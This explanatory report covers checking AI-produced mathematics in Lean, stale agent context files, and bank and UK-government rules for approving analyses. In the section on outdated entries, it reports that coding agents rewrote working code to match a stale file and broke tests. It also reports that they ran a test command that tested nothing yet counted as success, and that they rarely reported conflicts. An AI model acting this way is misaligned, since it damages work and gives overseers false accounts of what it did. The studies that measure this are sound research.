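A slip that makes a statement false tends to come to light because every attempt at a proof fails. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* uses the claim that every prime above 2 is odd. If somebody typed "below 2" by mistake, Lean would accept a proof immediately, because there are no primes below 2 and so the claim has no counterexamples. For the same reason, it would also accept a proof that every prime below 2 is even. The lecture calls such statements vacuous. It also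 warns about statements that establish less than the mathematician claims.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work, because it is right only if the definitions it uses are right. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The definitions that matter for that theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and in mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably make the list of groups wrong and the theorem false. But the evidence is indirect, and a vacuous statement could also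 be proved.

An unread definition can also cause trouble when other people build on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI in mathematics but think a rushed attempt to formalize the whole subject in Lean would probably do lasting damage.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI system, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people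 to find further errors.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. Lean's kernel can catch a mistake such as a wrong sign, so the episode shows the value of machine checking. Readers have to find the mistakes in manuscripts without code. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI reviewing system found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. Authors can often repair such mistakes, so the theorems are not necessarily all false. But human reviewers would struggle to check several hundred papers in the same way. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, had already faced this difficulty. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* quotes one of its organisers, Mohammed Abouzaid, on "how hard it is to check these solutions".

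Even when a paper comes with code, the code may not cover the paper's claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them (roughly one in eight), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI posted the code it had and never claimed that it proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean proof" beside the title could easily think it did.

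A December release has a similar gap. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. A single exception disproves it, and OpenAI found one and proved it in Lean. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six accompanying manuscripts state that there are infinitely many. A team that wanted to use this stronger result would have to examine the support for it beyond the Lean proof.

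### The Yang–Mills committee

In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. Physicists use theories of this type to describe forces between particles. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine the proof before the public saw it. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version ran to 1,147 pages.

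Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that their committee concentrated on whether the definitions and statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written one. They did not start by reading all of those pages, and they left the computer to check that the formal proof was valid.

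The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, because some other object could also satisfy the theorem. Proving that a field contains an animal with four legs does not prove that it contains a horse. The kernel could not detect the problem, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The announced result was therefore right, but OpenAI's own test could not have shown that.

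Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Credit is partly a matter of fairness, but a physicist who wants to understand or change the construction also needs to know where its ideas came from and who can explain them. For the same reason, a record of an AI-built analysis should name its sources even when the result is certain.

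The committee withheld OpenAI's material while it worked, which annoyed many mathematicians. Its members still think a short hold is worthwhile, because a result can then come out with an account of what it does and does not establish. But while five people held the material, nobody else could look for the weakness they found. By late November, they had concluded that the group that applies such a policy should not also set it. They released the remaining material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew of. A company could circulate an unreviewed forecast in the same way.

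### What rewriting a proof adds

The committee judged a theorem but not its proof. In October, two computer scientists went further with another AI-produced proof. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and researchers had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They had also assumed that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

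The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. It will not make anyone's software run faster. For a list of a billion numbers, n² ÷ n^1.9992 is about 1.017, so the saving is less than 2% before any overheads.

An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams says that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. If the original was correct, the theorem was already proved, but simplifying the proof meant working out which parts were unnecessary, and strengthening it meant seeing where the argument was weaker than it had to be. Peter Naur used similar abilities to judge whether programmers had a theory of their program. Other researchers can now also ask Vassilevska Williams and Alman about the argument, which they could not do with a proof checker.

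A tidier proof is not certain evidence of understanding, though. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his proofs because he still had small doubts about it. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean and simplified it without fully understanding it. An AI system could presumably tidy a proof too. Asking the people who rewrote a proof what each part is for, and what would go wrong without it, is safer than judging their understanding by how tidy the proof is.

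Mathematicians seem to want explanations even after a computer has verified a proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that people pair the formal proofs from Axiom's system with a written explanation. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that when the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November, Levent Alpöge released a four-page note with the Lean proof.

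### When the answer key is wrong

Checking an AI's work against a human solution assumes that the human solution is right. Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers had at first been marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions.

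This will happen more often as AI systems improve. Suppose that, out of 1,000 problems, the experts' reference solutions are wrong on 60 and an AI system's solutions are wrong on 20, with no overlap. The two will then disagree on 80 problems, and the AI will be right on 60 of them. A marker who always sides with the experts would give the AI 92% when it should get 98%.

The marker should therefore reopen both solutions whenever they differ. Checking a random sample of the matching answers would also show roughly how often the AI and the expert make the same mistake.

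The same applies to a group reviewing a forecast. A reviewer who reports an error may have misread a formula or assumed a different billing date, and the person or agent that built the forecast must be able to show this without seeming obstructive. It helps if the reviewer writes an objection the group can test, such as "February's revenue should be £480,200", instead of "the revenue looks too high".

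### The case for not understanding the proof

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people can leave complex reasoning to AI systems and proof checkers. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is short. Once it is written in Lean, a person has to judge only whether the Lean version faithfully expresses the theorem, which takes far less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

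Mathematicians' earlier practice strengthens this argument. No researcher can personally verify every result they use, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". They relied on referees, who also make mistakes. Someone who uses a theorem in their own work usually needs only its conditions and conclusion. Feeling that one has understood a proof is also poor evidence that it is right, since people sometimes find holes in arguments they thought they understood. If two independent kernels have accepted a proof of the right statement, a year of human study will add almost nothing to the case for believing it.

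Lean can help people work together even when they don't share an understanding of the whole. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, told the Simons Foundation that it lets people collaborate with others they have never met. One mathematician lays out the structure of a project, and people around the world fill in the parts. They can trust one another's contributions because Lean checks them all, and in this respect a formal statement works very well as a boundary object.

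This seems right about whether to believe a theorem. Understanding still helps with teaching, finding new questions and seeing what else a method can do, but a person can believe the theorem and use it without any of that. However, the argument depends on somebody having understood the statement. *Asking the Right Question* accepts this, and warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. For Yang–Mills theory, five specialists took several weeks to find out whether the statement was the right one.

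### Analyses without a formal statement

Part of the subscriber forecast is mathematics, and a computer could check that part completely. It could verify, for example, that if 10,000 people subscribe now, 2% of those remaining leave each month and nobody new joins, about 7,847 will remain after a year. People at the company have always argued about the assumptions, not this calculation. In mathematics, a proof settles the matter because nearly everyone accepts the usual axioms, but a forecast's assumptions are claims about customers, which a proof cannot establish.

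| What has to be right | Mathematical theorem | Subscriber forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The result follows from the assumptions | Lean's kernel checks it | Tests and recalculation can check it |
| Nobody has added an assumption | Comparator checks the axioms | Somebody compares the code with the record |
| The statement is what people meant | People read the statement and definitions | People read the specification |
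| The assumptions are true | Mathematicians agree on the axioms | People who know the customers look for evidence |

Checking scientific analyses has the same limit. A checker could prove that an agent's code drops every incomplete sample and no others, but not that the samples are incomplete by accident.

Some of the mathematicians' habits do carry over. The most useful is to have people write the test before the agent builds anything, and to keep it in a file that the agent cannot edit. For the subscriber forecast, the file could list the permitted assumptions and four tests:

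- With no churn, revenue stays at £500,000 a month.
- If every subscriber leaves in the first month, revenue falls to zero.
- Halving the number of subscribers at the start halves revenue in every month.
- Raising churn from 2% to 3% lowers the number left after 12 months from 7,847 to 6,938.

The team should then do what the Yang–Mills committee did and ask whether a wrong answer could pass. A forecast in which nobody ever leaves would pass the first and third tests, but the fourth would catch it. The fourth would also catch a churn rate that the agent had typed into the code. An agent can help by building a dozen deliberately faulty forecasts, and the team can add a test for each one that passes.

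A forecast that passes all four tests may still use the wrong churn rate. The head of finance can reasonably stop worrying about the code that multiplies 10,000 by 0.98 twelve times, but somebody still has to find out how many of last quarter's 900 cancellations the billing fault caused.

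## How does a shared record go out of date, and how do teams repair it?

Suppose customer support finishes its count on 30 November and finds that the billing fault caused 210 of last quarter's 900 cancellations. The other 690 amount to churn of 2.3% a month. The managers had agreed to reopen their decision if the fault explained fewer than 150 cancellations, so they keep it. The colleague who did the count posts the figure in a chat thread, but the decision record still has the words "Nobody knows how many." In February, the head of operations asks an agent for a hiring plan. The agent finds 2% in the record and plans to spend all the revenue the company would receive at that rate. At 2.3%, the company would receive about £100,000 less over the year.

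The record was accurate when the managers wrote it, but it went out of date because the company learned something new and nobody was responsible for updating the entry. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research saw records fail in similar ways in three teams, including their own.

### What happened in three teams

| Team | Period in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four members of a scientific team | March to June | Two group interviews, four individual interviews, five observed working sessions, some chat transcripts |
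| Seven members of a machine-learning research team | February to June | A workshop, seven interviews, a follow-up survey |
| The researchers' own team | March to October | Members' reflections and notes, meeting transcripts, the version history of their files |

The scientific team gave three different answers to the same question during what Lindley and colleagues call a question loop. In this loop, the agent kept asking questions until the members had settled their hypotheses, measures and terms. The team described its routine as "plan, question, question, final plan, then go on".

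Some of the discussion in these sessions went unrecorded, partly because the software was designed for only one person to give instructions. The team's shared repository did not highlight changes, members did not always check it for updates, and agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it became relevant.

The machine-learning team relied on a schedule of quarterly objectives, two-week sprints and weekly meetings for each group of features. Members corrected misunderstandings at the weekly meetings, but between meetings their ideas of the priorities could diverge without anyone noticing. Agents made this harder to manage because they increased the team's output, and nobody could keep up with all of it.

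The researchers' own team kept goals, specifications and a transcript of every meeting in a shared repository called the Assembly. Their agents consulted the goals and specifications first. But the members' thinking developed in meetings and while they were editing drafts, and often nobody updated the goals, so agents started from the team's old intentions. The newer reasoning was somewhere in the 186 transcripts, or had come up in exchanges with agents and was never saved to the repository.

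These are small studies. AI helped identify themes in the interviews, although researchers checked the themes against the original data. The Assembly's users were studying an environment they had built themselves. The cases are good evidence that records can fail in these ways, but they cannot show how often they do. Lindley and colleagues used the cases to develop a framework for keeping records usable, but nobody has yet tested it on a new project.

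### How an entry's status changes

The framework has three elements. Representations are the lasting descriptions of the work, such as goals, plans and roles. Coordination properties describe the status of a representation, for instance whether a plan is still current. Interaction mechanisms are the ways people check or change that status, such as asking a question, consulting a source or holding a review.

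In the researchers' own example, they wrote down the purpose of a meeting with an engineering stakeholder, and an agent turned it into an outline and then a presentation. The statement of purpose was current while the agent was working from it and became historical soon after the meeting, though not a word in the file had changed. The same terms describe what happened to the churn record:

| Part of the record | Status on 9 November | Status in February |
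|---|---|---|
| 2% as an estimate of churn | Accepted by finance, opposed by sales | Superseded by 2.3% |
| Reserve of £325,000 | Accepted by both | Upheld, since it covers the £100,000 shortfall |
| Reason for not waiting for more data: the budget is due on 16 November | Current | Historical |
| Agent with instructions to plan from 2% | Fit for its role | Needs new instructions |

Whether an entry is out of date also depends on who is using it and for what. The budget can stay at 2% because it has a reserve, but the hiring plan has none and needs the newer rate. Marking the whole record "current" or "out of date" would mislead one of the two managers.

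Lindley and colleagues describe a record's life as a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. The managers built an understanding at their November meeting and acted on it by setting the budget. Drift began when the count came in and only some people heard about it. To rebuild, the heads of finance and operations need to compare the record with the count before anyone makes a job offer. The managers don't have to agree about everything. If the head of sales still believes the rate is 3% and uses it to plan a campaign to keep customers, that may do no harm, provided the others know. It becomes a problem if somebody combines her campaign plan with a budget that uses a different rate.

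### When to stop and check

No team can recheck its whole record before every action. Lindley and colleagues suggest rechecking it at "consequential moments", when people are about to act on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Warning signs include an action that is hard to reverse, a transfer of responsibility and a commitment to one interpretation. Making job offers from the February plan would be such a moment, while updating a chart for a weekly meeting usually would not.

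Shared records often need repair at handoffs. When the scientific team passed agent-written code from one specialist to another, the recipient could often see what the code did but not why. Guan and Rieh cite a 2009 paper by Nikhil Sharma and George Furnas, which showed that people can take over work from shared artefacts alone, but that early, unstructured material is harder to build on than later, more coherent material. Somebody who inherits the subscriber forecast halfway through will therefore probably need a conversation, though a finished decision record might be enough by itself.

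An agent's log can supply some of what a departing colleague forgets. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026), 13 people worked under time pressure in a simulation where patients needed medicines and messages, and each then wrote a report for a successor. The researchers combined these reports with the system's log and estimated how much searching each version would save the next person. The median estimated saving was about 549 units for the combined reports and 159 for the people's own.

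The log was also more accurate. Reports that an AI system wrote from the log alone contained almost no false information, whereas people misremembered names and places, and some of those errors remained in the combined version. But about 35% of the clauses in people's reports were know-how, such as advice to focus on one patient at a time, which no log contained and the scoring did not count. Nobody took over the task, so the savings are estimates. The researchers' special software for merging the sources may not matter much, because a newer AI system did about as well with a single prompt.

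For the forecast, the outgoing analyst could have software list the files, runs and unfinished checks, then write a few sentences about what to watch for. The incoming analyst should read both and explain the state of the forecast back to her colleague. If she says that churn is 2%, her colleague can mention the count.

### Does giving agents more context help?

One remedy is to write more down for the agents. Software teams already do this in plain-text context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent loads at the start of each session. A typical file lists the main folders, the commands for testing the code and the team's conventions.

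Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, examined whether such context files help. They tested four combinations of agent and AI system on 300 programming tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written context files. AI-written files raised costs by 20% to 23% and slightly lowered the success rate. Developer-written files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. Neither change in the success rate was statistically significant, but the developer-written files did significantly better than the AI-written ones.

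The agents did pay attention to the files. When a file mentioned a software tool called uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and otherwise almost never. But overviews of the project did not help them reach the relevant code any sooner, presumably because they could find it by searching the project themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent needs and cannot get from the existing documentation, which would include the billing fault.

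Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs on 17 tasks, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. When agents narrowly failed, they usually had the facts they needed but made a design or coding mistake. A warning in one project's context file that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes did appear to save time. Claude ran the suite about 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it. Khatri also cites an earlier study in which context files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced, so their effect on cost is not settled.

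These experiments measured whether agents' code worked, not whether colleagues understood it or agreed on its purpose. They provide good reason not to expect longer files to produce better results, but little evidence about whether a record helps the people on a team.

### What agents do with an outdated entry

Context can do harm once it is wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the code followed one convention and the context file specified another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, changed working code so that it agreed with the outdated file. After 17 of these 20 rewrites, the code no longer passed the project's tests.

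Xu and Wu think this happens because the agent receives the file as an instruction and the code as information. Developers train AI systems to prioritise instructions over other information so that, for example, malicious text on a web page cannot take control of them. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own settings, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and in every run both agents reported the conflicts they had found.

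The sentence worked in this experiment because the file was always the outdated source. In real projects, the file may describe a goal that the code has not reached yet. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that 33 (18%) were already untrue when they were written. One team banned a library it was removing, although its code still imported that library 132 times. An agent that always copied the existing code might well add another import.

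A team with a forecast could make the same mistake by writing "churn: 2%" when it only hopes to reduce churn to 2%. It should label each entry as a fact, an assumption or a target. It would also be safer to tell its agents to stop and report any conflict between an entry and a newer source than to have them always prefer one.

Without such an instruction, a team may never hear about an outdated entry. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and ran agents 732 times on 22 bug-fixing tasks. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether or not the instruction was correct. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed, and agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the agents' software generally recorded it as a success. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet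 5.5 first checked its repair with this command, though it usually noticed the problem and found the right tests within a few steps.

Agents acted on an outdated instruction in 133 runs and told the user about it in only 21 of them. They never corrected the file or suggested that anyone should, which is unsurprising because nobody had asked them to maintain it. But the next agent would meet the same problem, so a series of good results is weak evidence that a record is up to date.

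Correcting an entry also worked better than deleting it. Sonnet typically needed about six steps to finish a task with the right test command and about eight with the outdated one. It also needed about eight with no command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

### How quickly records age

Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 references to files and folders that were correct when developers wrote them. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% became wrong, typically within about three weeks. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of these, mostly in the same change that moved or removed the file. The other 39% were still wrong when the study ended, and had been for a median of 59 days.

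References to files are unusually easy for software to check, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly the reasons for decisions go out of date. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on 356 projects, and it flagged references as outdated in 23.0% of them. One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were definitely outdated. A similar check could compare the £50 in the churn record with the price list every night, but it could not find the customer support count in a chat thread unless somebody had linked the thread and the record.

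Copies of a shared record can also differ from one another. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 386 pairs of matching sections in projects that kept separate files for different agents, and found that the guidance differed in 16.1% of the pairs. One project specified the formatting tool Prettier in one file and its rival Biome in another. Some differences may be deliberate, but a company that pastes its churn rate into the instructions for three agents will have to remember to change it three times. It would be safer to keep the rate in one place and have every agent read it from there.

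### A maintenance routine

The routine below applies these findings to the subscriber forecast. Most of the evidence comes from software projects, so a team should treat the routine as a starting point and drop any check that never finds anything.

| When | What to review | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finishes a check or changes a source | Every entry that depends on it, before the task counts as finished | The person who did the work |
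| Before an action that is hard to reverse | The status of each assumption behind the action | The person about to act, with the owners of those assumptions |
| Responsibility passes to someone else, or someone returns after a long absence | What has changed, what is undecided and why | The outgoing and incoming people together, or the returning person and a colleague |
| Once a month | Linked figures, reopening conditions and any conflicts that agents have reported | Software compares the figures; the head of finance reviews the rest |
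| When a member leaves or the team changes its agents | Owners' names and agents' instructions | The head of finance |

Only the owner of an assumption should mark it superseded. Anyone else, including an agent, can mark it "in doubt" and give a reason. If the owner has left, the people who accepted the original decision choose a new owner. If they cannot agree on a replacement for the old figure, the entry stays in dispute with both figures visible, as it did in November. Without a named owner, an agent may notice the conflict and carry on, and each colleague may assume that someone else will fix it.

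The head of finance owns the churn assumption, so he could write on 1 December: "2.3% replaces 2% as the estimate of monthly churn. The fault caused 210 of 900 cancellations. The budget stands because the reserve covers the difference." He should keep the old entry but move it out of the files that agents load automatically, where an agent might treat it as an instruction. If the team uses a tool such as IntentLint to check prompts against agreed rules, he also has to retire any rule that still specifies 2%, or the tool will keep warning people who use the right rate.

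He then has to tell the people the change affects. Lindley and colleagues point out that keeping others informed takes effort from both sender and reader, so people would soon stop reading automatic messages sent to the whole company about every edit. A short "used in" list on each entry would help. When the head of operations starts her hiring plan, she adds the plan to the list under churn, and she then hears about any change to the rate. If she starts after 1 December, she finds 2.3% already in the entry.

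The team should also give the whole record an end date, so that nobody has to maintain it indefinitely. Decision 14 covers the 2027 budget, so it can become historical on 31 December 2027. Anyone who wants to use its churn rate for 2028 would have to open a new decision and look at that year's cancellations.

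## Who may approve an AI-built analysis for use, and on what evidence?

The heads of finance and sales approved Decision 14, although each had asked an agent for one of the two forecasts behind it. Only an analyst on the finance team recalculated those forecasts, and the analyst's boss had a stake in the result. That may be good enough for a company of this size. A large bank would want somebody outside both departments to test a forecast this important and have the power to block its use. Banking has the most developed rules on who that should be, because US regulators have published guidance on it since 2011.

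### How US regulators want banks to check their models

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on risk models that underestimated how far losses would move together when markets came under stress. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, attributes the losses partly to a lack of independent challenge to those models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

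In this guidance, a "model" is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers a program that estimates how many borrowers will default, but not simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet or software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and regulators generally see more risk in a model that helps a bank meet legal requirements or manage its financial risks. A model that sets reserves against $20 billion of mortgages would therefore be highly material. One that predicts queues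 in branches probably would not be, so the bank might only list it, monitor its performance and check whether anyone starts using it for more important decisions.

Materiality is separate from a model's inherent risk, which comes from factors such as its complexity, assumptions and data quality, so a very simple model can be highly material. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound, accurate model can be dangerous if people misapply it, as they would by treating a cautious budget forecast as a sales target.

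Validation, the process of testing whether a model performs as expected, has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the design, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the developer's own tests.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's output with what happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

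A reviewer checking the subscriber forecast for conceptual soundness would question the assumption that churn is the same every month. For outcomes analysis, the reviewer would compare the 9,800 subscribers that finance expects at the end of January with the actual number. A new forecast has no outcomes yet, so reviewers often test it on past data. They have to choose that data carefully. The 2% churn rate came from the 2025 accounts, so a good fit to 2025 would prove very little.

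Validation normally comes before a model's first use. When a bank can't wait, the guidance suggests that it explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and restrict or closely monitor the model's use. The company with the subscriber forecast did something similar when it held back £325,000 instead of waiting for customer support to finish its count.

Effective challenge is the part of the guidance that deals most directly with who should check a model. The Federal Reserve describes it as critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

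The finance analyst who recalculated the forecasts had the expertise, but he was checking work his boss had commissioned, and he could hardly have ordered his boss to change it. The colleague in customer support was more independent and knew about the billing fault, but might not have been able to follow the formulas. A small company may have nobody who meets all three conditions. It can still have an analyst from another department test the formulas and customer support test the assumptions, as long as an executive is willing to delay the budget if either objects.

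The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but according to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. The article also predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they challenge their AI systems.

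### Where does a statistical model written by an agent fall?

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The regulators do not discuss conventional models that an agent has written, so the table below is an interpretation of their text, not their stated position.

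| What the bank uses | Probable position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| A statistical model of loan defaults that an agent wrote and the bank runs unchanged | Covered, as a conventional statistical model |
| A default model that an agent rewrites every month on its own | Unclear. Each version is statistical, but the agent is still part of the process |
| A language model's own estimate of whether a borrower will default | Excluded, as generative AI |
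| A spreadsheet that multiplies loan balances by a fixed default rate | Excluded, as simple arithmetic |

The first answer follows from the definition, which depends on what a method does, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote it. If this reading is right, the guidance still covers a bank's default model when an agent writes it. The guidance does not cover the agent itself, so the bank would validate the model under SR 26-2 and decide for itself how to control the agent.

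In the last case, if the agent estimated the default rate with a statistical method, that step may count as a model even though the multiplication doesn't. A reviewer who classifies the file as "just a spreadsheet" would miss the estimate, which is the only part worth challenging.

Even where the guidance clearly applies, the evidence it calls for may not be enough to review an agent's work. The guidance treats development as a matter of the developer's judgement, and reviewers weigh the evidence the developer produced. An agent can produce plenty of this evidence, but its account of its choices may be inaccurate, so reviewers would also need its log and the results of reruns.

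An analysis that falls outside the guidance can still be unsafe. Under SR 26-2, a bank's general risk management should still determine the controls for anything excluded. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same point. The subscriber forecast would be excluded at a bank because it is arithmetic, yet one of its inputs could move the budget by £325,000. A company writing its own rules would do better to base them on the consequences of an error than on whether an analysis qualifies as a model.

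### The OCC's framework for examiners

Regulators partly addressed the gap. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In May, according to Quartz (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that banks were relying on their existing risk-management frameworks.

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even a fairly ordinary chatbot, so the title is misleading for anyone who takes "superintelligence" to mean a machine far cleverer than people.

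The framework has 16 components. Like SR 26-2, it creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. It is still a good guide to what an examiner may ask.

The framework distinguishes two forms of human control, as summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a human "in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human "on the loop", the system runs while a person watches, with the authority and practical ability to step in. The suitable form depends partly on the possible consequences, the number of actions, and how easily the bank could reverse them.

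If agents produce 40 analyses a day and each takes 15 minutes to review properly, reviewing them all takes ten hours. A person who has only an hour cannot review them all properly, so their approval is a formality. It would be more honest to approve the material analyses individually and check a sample of the others.

Before first using a system, and again after any major change, a bank may document what the system should and should not do, what data it can use, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The OCC lists documentation and auditability, along with testing, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge, as evidence that controls keep working. Uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation. According to Morrison Foerster, banks may also base the independence of their checks on how quickly a system changes and how much its answers vary.

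The most useful idea for other organisations is that risk depends on consequences and on how much authority people give the system, not on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that can change departments' spending limits needs stricter approval than one that produces a forecast for a meeting, even if the forecast uses much harder mathematics.

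NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Better Markets accuses the OCC of ignoring the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. An approval process that assesses only harm to the bank could easily miss harm to applicants, who take no part in the review.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own playbook, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). It sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Of these, a bank can prepare the documents in advance. Once an examination has begun, it can hardly reconstruct who approved an analysis months earlier and what they had seen.

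### Four roles in the UK government

The UK government divides up the work of approval. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is its guidance on all kinds of analysis, from actuarial work to social research. The first edition appeared in 2015, after a review of the government's models. The current edition adds advice on AI and other "black box" models, whose workings people cannot see or easily understand.

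| Role | Main duties | Who it could be for the subscriber forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Sets out what the analysis is for, agrees the approach and accepts the result | The head of finance |
| Analyst | Designs, carries out and first checks the analysis | The person who instructs the agent |
| Assurer | Reviews those checks, adds others and reports errors | An analyst outside finance and sales |
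| Approver | Examines the work of the analyst and assurer, and confirms that the checks were suitable | The chief executive |

One person can hold several roles when an analysis is quick or simple, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. A committee can fill a role as long as one person is accountable for it.

The AQuA Book does not explain how to apply these roles when an agent does most of the analyst's work. A sensible reading is that whoever instructs the agent is the analyst, because an agent cannot be accountable. If so, having the same agent review its forecast in a new chat is part of the analyst's own checking, and the company still needs an assurer.

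The label "black box" should also be used with care. The Government Analysis Function usually classes AI models as black boxes, but anyone who can read formulas can inspect a spreadsheet that an AI system has written. Ten thousand lines of code can be inspected too, but if nobody has read them, they are effectively a black box to the approver.

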